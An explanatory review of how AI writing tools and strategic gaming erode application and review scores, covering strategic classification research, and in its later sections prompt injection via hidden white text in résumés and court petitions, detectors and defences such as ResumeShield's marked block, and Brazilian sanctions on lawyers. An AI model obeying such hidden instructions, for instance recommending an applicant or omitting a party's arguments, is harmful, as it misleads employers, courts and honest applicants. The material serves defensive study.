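The average score was 5.16 before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Applications from late March 2024 onwards averaged 7.50, and those that used the site's own AI writing tool, introduced in April 2023, averaged 11.88 in the same period. Individual workers' scores also rose, so the increase wasn't just due to better writers joining the site.

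Before LLMs, employers had good reason to care about tailoring. Workers who spent longer on an application tended to score higher for tailoring, even compared with their own other applications, and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. They spent only a minute and a half on an application on average. Employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in the score as much as a bid about $26 lower, on jobs paying $30 to $250.

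By 2024, a typical increase in the score was worth only about $15, and the score no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job well. The time spent on the application still predicted this, but employers can't see how long an applicant spent. Among applications written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer had lower scores.

Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT, inferring workers' abilities and costs from their bids and the time they spent applying. To estimate who loses when applications stop being informative, they simulated the same market with employers judging workers only by price and visible facts such as reputation. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers got hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs and so charged more. Without a good application to justify the price, they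 lost jobs to cheaper rivals. The visible facts were a poor substitute for applications because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

Employers lost almost nothing in the simulation because a 5% fall in wages roughly made up for the weaker workers. The 19% describes a market in which written applications are completely useless, though people sometimes quote it as a count of real hires. The $15 suggests that applications still had some of their value in 2024.

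Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers responded to the tool's introduction. They analysed 5.8 million applications from eight months of 2023 and measured tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between the application and the job advert. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, so they could be compared with workers who couldn't. Using it raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Gaining access helped the weakest writers most, so differences between applicants narrowed.

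After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from an employer) weakened by 52%. It weakened by about half among employers who had recently hired on the site and by just over a quarter among the others. Employers turned to work history instead, and the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score became 22% stronger. This favours established workers over newcomers, who have no history to show.

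Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. This doesn't contradict the simulation, which predicted small changes in both even if applications became useless, and overall figures can't show whether employers hired less able people. The researchers also found that an application was more likely to win an offer when the worker spent longer than usual editing the tool's draft. Workers may have tried harder for jobs that particularly suited them, so the editing itself may explain only part of the difference.

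### Is polishing gaming?

The best argument for polishing is that poor writing hides good work. A programmer with weak English may be excellent at the job, and an AI-written application can remove a disadvantage that had little to do with programming. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which help with spelling and grammar got more workers hired without making employers less satisfied with them. If the better writing had misled employers, some should have been disappointed. A clearer paper also saves its readers time.

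This argument works less well for the rewritten papers. AI reviewers rate a paper's soundness, contribution and presentation separately. In the study by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the new abstracts raised the soundness and contribution ratings more than the presentation rating, even though a new abstract can improve a paper's presentation but not the soundness of its experiments.

A defender could reply that a clearer abstract helps the reviewer detect strengths that were already there. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue against this because the new abstracts were no more fluent than the old ones. But they measured fluency by how well an old language model could predict the words, which is a poor measure of clarity, and the instructions for their most effective rewrites asked for clearer text. Yang and colleagues have better evidence against it. Rounds of revision that included local polishing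 led to an improved version only 28% of the time, slightly less than the average round, compared with 49% for rounds that changed the paper's comparison with earlier research.

Researchers could settle the question by showing both versions to human experts who don't know which is which, but none of these studies did. If the experts also rated the revised paper as sounder, the original was probably unclear, or people are as easily swayed as AI reviewers. Authors have always written to persuade human reviewers, but only with AI can they try 20 abstracts on the same reviewer for a dollar before submitting.

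A tailored job application letter used to show that the applicant had read the advert and cared enough to respond to it. An AI-written letter may be just as relevant and entirely true, but it no longer shows this. It makes the applicant look more interested in the job than they are, even if they have no intention of gaming anything.

AI writing tools also hurt applicants who don't use them. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for applications written with Freelancer.com's tool and by 36% for those written without it. Some of the second group may have used ChatGPT instead. The rest wrote their own applications but got less credit for doing so, because employers couldn't tell which applications were written without AI.

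## Why a score tells less once people write for it

Employers on Freelancer.com could learn something about a worker from a tailored application until software made tailoring easy. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, described this kind of decline in the 1970s. He argued that the more people rely on a number for decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort whatever it is supposed to monitor. He thought school tests, for example, could measure achievement well under normal teaching but not when teachers taught to the test.

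The British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. In its popular form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) apply the idea to a prediction rule fitted to honest data and then used on people who manipulate the inputs. ETS similarly fitted e-rater to sincere essays. The paper shows how some standard ways of fitting such a rule lead to biased predictions, and how a designer who knows what manipulation costs can correct them.

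Campbell's and Goodhart's observations don't predict how much information a score will lose or who will be worse off. Researchers have had to predict these by modeling what people do when they know how a score works.

### A cutoff and the people below it

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules applied to people who know the rule and change their features in response. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game. The assessor announces a rule. Each person then decides whether to change their features, which costs them something, and the assessor applies the rule to the changed features without seeing the originals. A person with features x chooses new features x′ to maximise

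(value of the decision on x′) − c(x, x′),

where c is the cost of the change. The assessor wants the decisions to be right for the original features. For example, children from homes with more books tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books to select pupils. Parents who knew this might fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

Suppose an exam should pass everyone whose writing deserves at least 70 points out of 100. Passing is worth 1 to each candidate, and each point gained by gaming costs 0.1. A candidate who deserves 65 will pay 0.5 to reach 70. A candidate who deserves 60 would have to pay exactly 1, so gaming and failing are equally attractive. If such candidates choose to game, everyone at 60 or above passes. (Hardt and colleagues assume that people do nothing in a tie, which would make it everyone above 60.)

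Now suppose a new writing tool cuts the cost to 0.02 per point. Candidates will add as many as 50 points, so everyone at 20 or above passes. A score of exactly 70 used to mean the writing was worth between 60 and 70, but now it could be worth anything between 20 and 70.

The examiner could raise the cutoff to 80. If gaming takes the same effort as before, everyone at 70 or above can still pass, which is what the examiner originally wanted. But candidates between 70 and 80 now have to game the exam to get a result they already deserve. A candidate at 75 must put in 0.5 units of effort, and fails if they refuse to game or don't know how.

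Now that gaming is easier, the cutoff would have to be 120, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Even with a cutoff of 100, everyone who would score 50 or above without gaming would pass, so raising the cutoff can't fix the exam once gaming is easy enough.

Real assessors use many features, which makes the best rule harder to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for simple kinds of cost, such as the price of extra books, but prove that the general problem is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of how hard it would be for spammers to change their reviews. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when they assumed only a little gaming.

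### Rewarding study instead of tricks

The basic game treats every change as gaming, whether parents buy books for show or to read to their children. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a rule can encourage the kind of effort the assessor wants.

Their main example is a student with limited time and a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework score alone. If the grade depends only on the test, the student does better by cheating. If the two scores count equally, an hour of study adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 3, so the student studies.

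More generally, the teacher can find weights that make studying the best choice if

(2 / 3) + (2 / 3) ≥ 1,

where each fraction is the effect of studying on a score divided by the effect of the trick that raises the same score. The sum here is 4/3, which means that replacing an hour of study takes 80 minutes of cheating and copying. If each trick added 5 points an hour, the sum would be 4/5. The student could then replace an hour of study with 48 minutes of tricks, and no choice of weights would make it worthwhile to spend all their time studying.

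Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that a weighted sum of features can encourage any mix of effort that a more complicated rule can, provided that rule never penalises a better score. Adding up features therefore doesn't by itself stop essay scorers like e-rater from encouraging people to learn to write. These scorers are harder to game when each trick raises only one feature and learning to write raises most of them.

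LLMs weaken this protection because a single request can improve a text's grammar, vocabulary and organisation in seconds. If using an LLM raises every scored feature more than the same effort spent practising would, no weighting of those features can make practice the better choice. A supervised exam avoids the problem by preventing candidates from using an LLM.

The result assumes that the assessor knows how each kind of effort affects the scores, and that people make the best possible use of their time. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave behavioural biases to future work.

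### Some people are better at gaming

A score can remain accurate if everyone games it equally well. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out that when each extra point earns the same reward and everyone is equally good at gaming, everyone's features shift by the same amount. The assessor can then subtract the shift, though people may still waste a lot of effort on gaming.

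A score becomes less informative when people differ in how well they game it. *Muddled Information* (2019), by the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, showed that an observer then can't tell whether a high score reflects quality or skill at gaming, and that the problem gets worse as the stakes rise.

Suppose the quality of applicants varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the points they gain by gaming vary with a standard deviation of 2. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality is

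10² / (10² + 2²) ≈ 96%.

If higher stakes lead everyone to add five times as many points, the standard deviation from gaming rises to 10 and the share falls to 50%. With ten times as many points, the share falls to 20%. A score can therefore be very accurate in a research study, where nothing depends on it, but much less accurate when employers use it to decide whom to hire.

The effect depends on how the ability to game a score relates to quality. If better applicants can also raise their scores more easily, gaming can make the scores more informative. In his 1973 theory of job-market signalling, the economist Michael Spence similarly argued that a qualification can reveal ability, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people can get it more easily. Tailored applications seem to have worked partly in this way before ChatGPT.

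### Who pays for a strict rule

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli and colleagues, 2018) measures the harm a strict rule does to people who deserve to pass. It defines "social burden" as the lowest cost at which a qualified person can get accepted, averaged over all qualified people. The table gives the social burden for the exam, assuming that candidates' deserved scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and each added point costs 0.1.

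| Cutoff | Candidates who pass but shouldn't | Average cost to qualified candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10% | 0 |
| 75 | 5% | 0.04 |
| 80 | none | 0.17 |

Raising the cutoff reduces the examiner's mistakes but increases the burden on qualified candidates. Milli and colleagues show that institutions face this trade-off in strategic settings more generally. Their measure includes the burden of getting accepted even for people who don't take it on. A candidate at 75 who refuses to game the exam therefore adds 0.5 to the total when the cutoff is 80, although the real harm to that candidate is failing the exam.

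Candidates who have a coach or a good writing tool may find it much easier than others to raise their scores. In 2019 Lily Hu and colleagues showed that when raising a score is harder for one group, even an assessor using the best available decision rule will wrongly accept some members of the advantaged group and wrongly reject some members of the other.

Suppose each added point takes coached candidates 0.05 units of effort and uncoached candidates 0.2, and passing is worth 1 unit of effort to everyone. Coached candidates will then add up to 20 points and uncoached candidates up to 5. With a cutoff of 80, coached candidates can pass if their original score is at least 60, while uncoached candidates need at least 75. If candidates deserve to pass with an original score of 70 or more, the right cutoff is 90 for coached candidates and 75 for uncoached ones. Any cutoff in between passes some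 coached candidates who don't deserve it and fails some uncoached candidates who do.

### Giving the score less weight

An assessor could rely less on scores instead of demanding higher ones. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), also by Frankel and Kartik, works out how far to reduce that reliance.

A simple version of their problem has one score. Quality has a variance of 1, and so does gaming ability, which is unrelated to it. The assessor gives the score a weight w, and each person inflates their score by w times their gaming ability, because a higher weight makes gaming more rewarding. After subtracting the average inflation, the assessor estimates quality as w times the score. The average squared error is

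(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term grows as the weight falls, because the assessor then underestimates real differences in quality. The second term comes from gaming and rises steeply with the weight, because a higher weight leads people to game more and gives their gaming more influence on the assessor's judgment.

| How the assessor chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Fit it to honest data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
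| Keep refitting it to new data until it settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Choose it in advance, allowing for people's responses | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |

In this example, a weight fitted to honest data is as bad as ignoring the score. Refitting it solves most of the problem, and choosing the weight in advance gives a small further improvement.

It may be hard to stick to the lower weight. People game less at 0.59, so the data appear to justify a weight of about 0.74, but an assessor who raised the weight to that level would bring the gaming back. The lower weight also helps only if the assessor has enough influence to change how people behave. ETS may have that influence over how its candidates write, but one employer among thousands has little effect on how people write their résumés, so it gains little from using the lower weight.

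Refitting doesn't always produce a stable rule either. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated a rule with three features, where the best predictor was also the easiest to game. The first version gave this feature a large weight, so people gamed it, and the refitted version gave it almost none. People then stopped gaming it, it became a good predictor again, and the next version restored the large weight.

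Each version of the rule fitted its own training data well, with a squared error below 2. In use, the error alternated between roughly 4,200 and 1,500. A rule that allowed for gaming from the start had an error of about 7. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to show how badly refitting can fail, so the size of the difference isn't typical.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues also tested such a rule on real people, which they believe nobody had done before. They built a smartphone app that imitated Kenya's "digital credit" services, which decide whom to lend to by analysing how people use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults then had an outstanding digital credit loan. Borrowers had reason to game the lenders' rules, and one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule before taking $30,000 in a day.

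Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid 1,557 people in the Nairobi area according to what their phone use suggested about them, such as whether they had a high income. The researchers fitted a standard rule to data from some early weeks, when participants had no incentive to change their behaviour. In other weeks, they offered randomly chosen rewards for particular behaviours, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to measure how easily people could change those behaviours. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly as the number of people called during working hours. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

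The researchers then looked for a "strategy-robust" rule that would predict best after people had responded to it. To identify high earners, the standard rule added 0.625 US cents for each call made, deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents for each text sent. It ignored texts received and instead deducted a little for texts in the evening, which were harder to change.

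In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned them to the standard or the robust rule, and either told them the rule or kept it hidden. One disclosed rule paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten evening texts, plus 5 for every ten calls made (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, online appendix). Participants who saw a rule could use a calculator in the app to see what different behaviour would earn.

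The table shows how far weekly payments typically were from what each person should have received given their actual characteristics. It combines the results for all the characteristics tested.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. When the robust rule was disclosed, its error was 9.3% higher than the hidden standard rule's, so it avoided 59% of that increase. The 59% estimate has a wide margin of error, about 37 percentage points either way.

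The rules weren't very accurate to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was almost as large as the average payment. For income alone, the disclosed robust rule's advantage over the standard one could easily be due to chance. Still, the experiment shows that real people game a rule when they can see it, and that an assessor can limit the damage by measuring in advance how people are likely to respond.

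Those measurements took weeks of payments to hundreds of people, so a survey might be a cheaper start. In the 2020 version of the paper, Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how much Kenyans would change each behaviour. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs, although they thought gaming was easier than it was. A testing company could ask coaches similar questions about the essay features it scores.

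### How much can any rule learn from a cover letter?

The Kenyan rules were weighted sums, so a cleverer rule might have done better. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, set limits on what any rule can achieve. In their model, an employer with a fixed number of places knows each applicant's credentials and work history. It has to infer other qualities from "reports", such as cover letters and take-home assignments. An applicant whose hidden quality is x can submit a stronger report r at a cost of

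c((r − x) / θ),

where θ is the applicant's manipulation ability and the cost c rises faster and faster as the exaggeration grows. Reports that don't exaggerate are free. The employer announces its rule before applicants choose their reports.

Qian and Yu prove that the benefit of using reports shrinks to zero as differences in manipulation ability among applicants with the same credentials grow without limit. This is true of every possible rule, including those that admit some applicants by lottery. The best rule then selects almost the same people as the employer would by looking only at credentials and work history. Qian and Yu call this "strategic feature collapse".

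They also give an upper bound on the benefit for finite differences in ability. It comes from comparing pairs of applicants with the same credentials. If every gap had its typical size, the average gain per applicant could be at most about

½ × (gap in value to the employer) × √c(gap in hidden quality / gap in manipulation ability).

Suppose the gaps in value and hidden quality are both 1 and the cost is the square of the amount in brackets. The bound is then 0.05 if the gap in manipulation ability is 10, and 0.005 if it is 100. The employer can't avoid the bound by designing a better rule, because a high report could still come from either a good applicant or a mediocre one who can exaggerate easily.

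In this model, the collapse comes from differences in ability, and a general improvement doesn't cause it. If everyone's ability rises from between 1 and 2 to between 100 and 101, the theorem no longer applies, because the employer can ask everyone for stronger reports. The employer has a much harder problem if some applicants stay near 1 while others approach 100.

It isn't clear that AI is increasing the differences. On Freelancer.com, the writing tool helped the weakest writers most, and Qian and Yu cite similar evidence. But their model puts no upper limit on how strong a report can be. Real letters do have a limit, much as the exam can't have a cutoff of 120, so a tool that made everyone's letter nearly perfect could make letters useless without increasing the differences.

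Qian and Yu also assume that manipulation ability is unrelated to hidden quality among applicants with the same credentials. They give the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill at surgery. The assumption would be much less plausible for copywriters.

Until the collapse is complete, reports can still be useful for some applicants. Qian and Yu propose a "dual-track" system that directly admits people with strong credentials and lets some of the rest try to qualify through a demanding report. As applicants differ more in their ability to manipulate reports, the second track fills fewer places but captures almost all the remaining benefit of reports. The system also spares the strongest applicants from writing letters that are unlikely to change the decision.

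Applicants bear the burden of producing reports, so an employer has little reason of its own to spare them. In the model, an employer that cares only about whom it hires may keep requiring reports that no longer affect its choice. The burden on applicants can be nearly as great as the value of the job to them.

### What people know about the rule

These models usually assume that people know the rule and respond to it in their own best interest. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) points out that people may misperceive a rule, or may not understand it because it is secret or too complex.

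The Kenyan experiment shows how much difference this makes. When participants could see the rule, 75.4% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded. When it was hidden, only 38.5% did. Participants who tried to look like high earners without knowing the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, although high earners do the opposite. (These two changes were small enough to be due to chance.)

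People who don't know a scoring rule can find plenty of advice on gaming it. Björkegren and colleagues ran a quick Google search for their 2020 paper, which suggested that more than 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score". Someone who follows bad advice puts effort into gaming the score and gains nothing, like the candidates whose coaches told them to talk like a robot. Bad advice can still make a score less informative, because it changes people's answers in ways unrelated to their ability.

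Many people also don't use a trick even when it costs almost nothing. If expense were the only deterrent, the exam model would predict that nearly every job applicant would hide white text in their résumé, but only about one résumé in a hundred contains any. Some applicants haven't heard of the trick, some think it's wrong and some are afraid of getting caught. A model can include fear and conscience as deterrents, but an assessor would then have to estimate how strong they are for each group of applicants.

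Björkegren and colleagues measured costs carefully but still overestimated the harm from gaming. Their model predicted that the standard rule's error would rise to $7.78 when people could see the rule, but the actual error was $4.64. The prediction for the robust rule was closer, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. Such a model is probably more reliable for choosing between rules than for predicting how much damage gaming will do.

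The exam model also doesn't limit how many people can pass, so it leaves out the competition between applicants that makes a hidden sentence useless once every résumé contains it.

### Does secrecy help?

The Kenyan results give some support for secrecy. Both hidden rules were more accurate than either disclosed one, and participants who had to guess often guessed wrong. But they received a new challenge each week and had few chances to learn from their mistakes, whereas test candidates and job applicants can compare results for years.

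Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution because information about a rule can leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. The mother who worked out Edgenuity's grading needed only her son's answers and the answer key. Secrecy may also fail suddenly, as it did for the Kenyan lender, and an assessor that relied on it will then have no other protection.

The robust rule is useful even to an assessor that wants to keep its rule secret. It gives extra protection if the rule leaks, and it was at least as accurate as the standard rule when both were hidden.

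Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that secrecy also creates inequality between insiders who know how a system works and outsiders who don't. In the exam, the examiner raised the cutoff from 70 to 80, expecting candidates to add ten points. If only coached candidates know how to add them, a coached candidate who deserves 70 will pass and an uncoached one who deserves 79 will fail. The uncoached candidate would have passed if nobody had ever gamed the exam, because the cutoff would have stayed at 70.

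Keeping a rule secret also removes any incentive to improve in response to it. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, the student chooses to study because the teacher has announced that the test and the homework both count. Applicants may also have a legal right to some information, since European Union data protection law requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

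Hardt and colleagues accept that an assessor may sometimes need secrecy to make accurate decisions. Even then, it could publish the qualities it wants but not the features it measures. If an employer says it wants payroll experience, an experienced clerk knows to describe theirs, whereas knowing how many points each matching word earns is useful mainly to people who want to game the score.

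## Detecting, blocking and punishing manipulation

Even a well-designed scoring rule needs protection against text that a human reader can't see. Suppose the help desk worker from the earlier example applies for another job. Her résumé again ends with white text that names Azure, which she has never used, and tells any AI to recommend her. The employer can look for the hidden text, keep it from influencing the model, have a person check the result, or penalise her for adding it.

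### Two ways to find hidden text

HireEZ uses two detectors, both of which Zhang and colleagues describe. The Hybrid Cascade Detector starts with four checks on each piece of text in a PDF: whether the type is too small to read, whether its colour is too close to the background, whether that part of the page looks uniform, and whether it contains almost no ink. To compare colours, the detector treats their amounts of red, green and blue as coordinates and calculates the distance

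d = √((R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²).

Each amount runs from 0 to 255, so black text on a white page has a distance of about 442, and white text has a distance of 0. The last two checks use an image of the page, so they can also catch text that has a normal size and colour in the file but doesn't show up, for example because it is transparent.

About 2% of résumés fail at least one check. An LLM then reads the suspicious excerpts and classifies each as an accident or an attempt to influence screening. Because the LLM reads only these excerpts, the whole process averages 1.35 seconds and costs about $0.0001 per résumé.

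The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer gives an LLM a picture of every page along with the text layer, and prompts it to list the words that are in the text layer but not in the picture. It doesn't need a separate rule for each way of hiding text, so it may catch tricks that the four checks miss. However, it sometimes reports visible text as hidden, and it can time out on very long résumés. It takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents per résumé. Running it on the nearly 200,000 résumés in the study would cost about $2,680, compared with $20 for the cheaper detector.

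Both detectors use an LLM to read text that may have been written to influence an LLM. Barach cites research arguing that this makes LLMs unreliable detectors, since hidden text could be aimed at the detector too. The four checks on size, colour and ink don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on what the words mean.

### Why general detectors failed

Security researchers had already built detectors for prompt injection in any kind of text. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard is a classifier trained on many attacks. PromptArmor uses an LLM to check whether a text contains an injection, and DataSentinel uses an LLM further trained to be more sensitive to injected instructions.

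| Detector | Manipulated résumés found | Share of flags that were correct | Honest résumés flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 of 100 | 58.3% | about 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5 of 100 | 45.5% | about 6 |
| DataSentinel | 87 of 100 | 0.9% | over 9,000 |

The last column follows from the other two. DataSentinel did worse than chance because it flagged a larger share of the honest résumés than of the manipulated ones. If an employer flagged every résumé, 1% of the flags would be correct.

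These detectors analyze only the words, and most hidden text in résumés reads like ordinary résumé content. One applicant had hidden a list of programming tools that would have looked normal if it had been visible. The hidden passages are also short compared with the rest of the résumé, which makes them harder to detect.

PromptArmor and PromptGuard may have done better at detecting instructions, their intended task, than the table suggests. If the test résumés resembled the recent hireEZ set, only about ten of the 100 contained an instruction, so the seven that PromptArmor caught could be most of them. Catching only instructions wouldn't help an employer much, though, since hidden keywords can also raise a résumé's rank.

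The test can't show how much better hireEZ's own detectors are. Both detectors had already flagged all 100 manipulated résumés, so neither could have missed any.

### The concealment dilemma

ResumeShield, the open-source program that Barach released with the study of the same name, looks for signs of hidden text as well as phrases addressed to the assessor. Barach tested it on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained an instruction. Half of the instructions used familiar wording, and half used paraphrases chosen to avoid the phrases the program looks for.

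The program found 68 of the 72 instructions, missing only four that were paraphrased and in plain view. Honest applicants have little reason to make text invisible, so the program could flag hidden instructions whatever their wording, and it caught all of them.

An applicant can easily reword an instruction to avoid the phrase check, but has to leave it visible to avoid the checks for hidden text, where any recruiter who opens the résumé can read it. Barach calls this the "concealment dilemma".

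The argument is convincing as long as somebody opens the résumé and the software can detect every way to hide text. Barach chose both the hiding methods and the checks for them, so a perfect result on hidden instructions isn't surprising. The program can't yet read PDF or Word files, which offer more ways to hide text.

The program flagged none of the 32 clean documents, but the sample is small. A program that wrongly flagged 9% of honest résumés would still flag none of 32 about one time in twenty.

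### Keeping hidden text from influencing the model

ResumeShield also cleans the text before the screening model receives it. It keeps only the words that would appear on the page, removes invisible characters and lookalike letters, and deletes phrases that it recognises as instructions. It then places the remaining text in a marked block. The employer's instructions, outside the block, tell the model to assess the contents and never obey them. The program also deletes any copies of the block's markers from the résumé so that an applicant can't end the block early.

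Barach tested the filters and the marked block separately, counting an instruction as effective if it changed the screening result.

| Defence | Instructions that still worked |
|---|---|
| None | 72 of 72 (100%) |
| Delete recognised instructions | 44 (61.1%) |
| Keep only visible text | 24 (33.3%) |
| All three filters | 12 (16.7%) |
| Marked block alone | 0 |
| Filters and marked block | 0 |

Visible-text extraction failed to stop 24 instructions, the same number that appeared on the visible page, either in plain letters or with odd characters mixed in. Half of those 24 were paraphrases, which would account for the 12 that survived all three filters.

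The zeros mean much less than they seem to because the screener was a simple simulation, not an LLM, and Barach programmed it to obey instructions outside the block and ignore those inside. Barach acknowledges that a real model would follow this rule only partly, but maintains that the test shows separation works better than filtering. It doesn't really show this, since no filter could beat separation when the screener always follows the rule.

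Roy and colleagues' tests on real LLMs are better evidence. Clear separation greatly reduced the risk in those tests, though not for every model.

Separation also doesn't help against hidden text that contains no instruction, which is most of the hidden text in résumés. If the help desk worker's white text reaches the model inside a marked block, the model may ignore her instruction but still credit her with Azure, because it is supposed to assess the skills in the block. Extracting only the visible text removes both the instruction and the mention of Azure. The benchmark contained only instructions, and Barach lists fake qualifications as future work. An employer that could choose only one of these defences should probably read only the visible text.

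Employers can use both defenses on every résumé, including those that no detector has flagged, because they require little computation. ResumeShield's checks and filters took less than half a millisecond for each of its short test documents, and the markers and warning add only about 55 tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process.

Neither defence would help if she wrote "Azure" in black. They also have no effect on reworded abstracts or padded essays, where the manipulation is in the text the assessor is supposed to read.

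### What to do with a flagged résumé

A detector can flag an honest applicant because of their résumé template. False alarms in the hireEZ study included decorative text, fragments of watermarks from file converters, and oddly formatted headers and footers. At the Hybrid Cascade Detector's error rate in that study, an employer with 10,000 applications would get about 110 correct flags and 18 wrong ones.

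If the software automatically rejected every flagged résumé, those 18 people would lose their chance because of their formatting. Barach adds that the harm is likely to be uneven, because unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates an applicant has access to.

Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person, with the evidence. The check shouldn't take long, because hireEZ's detectors identify the suspicious words and a recruiter can compare them with the page. Finding out who put the words there is harder, since they may have come from a template or a résumé-writing service. A recruiter can phone the applicant to ask, as Louis Taylor did.

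The decision is less urgent if the software has already removed the hidden text. The employer can then rank the visible résumé like any other and ask about the hidden text only if the applicant reaches the shortlist.

### What a second reader can miss

Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*, an American law firm's advice to employers, calls meaningful human review "the single most important safeguard". A human reader on the GRE sees the essay itself and would give BABEL's nonsense a low score, whatever score the software gave it. A person who sees only the software's report on a document is a much weaker check.

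CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), guidance for judges in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, gives an example in which a lawyer hides an instruction telling the court's AI to leave the other side's arguments out of its summary. A judge could check every sentence of the summary against the file, find them all correct and still not notice what was missing. To be sure of catching the omission, someone would have to read the original filings, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

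The guidance tells judges to use AI only for limited tasks, such as summarising and extracting information, and never to let it weigh evidence or decide a case. This reduces the damage a hidden instruction can do, but the instruction could still bias a summary. The guidance also suggests having a second AI model check the first one's output, which would probably help most if the two models had different weaknesses.

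Employers have a similar problem with applications they never read. A recruiter who reads only the 20 highest-ranked résumés may catch someone who cheated to get into that group, but won't see the better applicant who was pushed down to 21st. Reading a random sample of the rejected résumés, much as ETS samples TOEFL responses, would give the employer some idea of how often this happens.

### Checking claims and supervising tests

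If the help desk worker claims in visible text to know Azure, the employer has to check whether that's true. It can contact her previous employer, ask for a certificate and verify it with the issuer, or give her an Azure problem to solve. These checks work equally well against hidden claims, visible lies and an LLM's exaggerations, because they don't depend on the résumé's wording.

They also take time, so employers usually save them for the last few candidates. By then, applicants who lied may already have displaced honest ones. Suppose an employer shortlists ten of 200 applicants and discovers that three of the ten invented their skills. It can reject those three, but the honest applicants who ranked 11th to 13th benefit only if it goes back to the list. It could also reduce the problem earlier by giving less weight to parts of the application that are easy to inflate.

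A supervised test prevents candidates from submitting a file with hidden text or having an LLM write their answers, but they can still memorise templates, as some do for the Pearson Test of English. The test also has to measure the right skill. A supervised essay about Azure would reward good writing as well as knowledge of Azure, so having the applicant fix a broken Azure account would be better.

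Research papers are harder to check in this way. A journal can ask for the data and code behind a result, but somebody then has to rerun the analysis, and even that won't show whether the experiment took place as described.

### Lawyers who hid instructions from the court

Conferences can reject papers from authors who hide instructions, and courts have begun to impose penalties too. The penalties are clearer in the 2026 court cases than in hiring, because judges have to explain their decisions.

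On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers over an instruction hidden in a petition. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, calls the ruling the first public precedent of its kind in Brazil. According to Mintz, the white text instructed the court's AI not to challenge the petition, whatever other instructions it had. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1497* reports that Galileu, the AI tool that Brazil's labour courts use, detected the text. The fine was about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

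Other cases followed quickly. In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 for inserting hidden commands (PB Agora, *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos*, 2026). By early July, a labour court in Bahia had sanctioned another lawyer after Galileu detected a hidden prompt (OECD, *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System*, 2026).

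In the Supreme Court's first case, in September, two justices voted to fine a lawyer who had admitted the strategy and blamed "anguish", according to Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*. One of them, Cristiano Zanin, denied using AI for his votes. On 1 October Justice Alexandre de Moraes imposed a fine of R$5,000 over hidden commands in a petition, Pontes (2026) reports in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*. The lawyer represented a defendant in the case over the attacks of 8 January 2023 on Brazil's government buildings.

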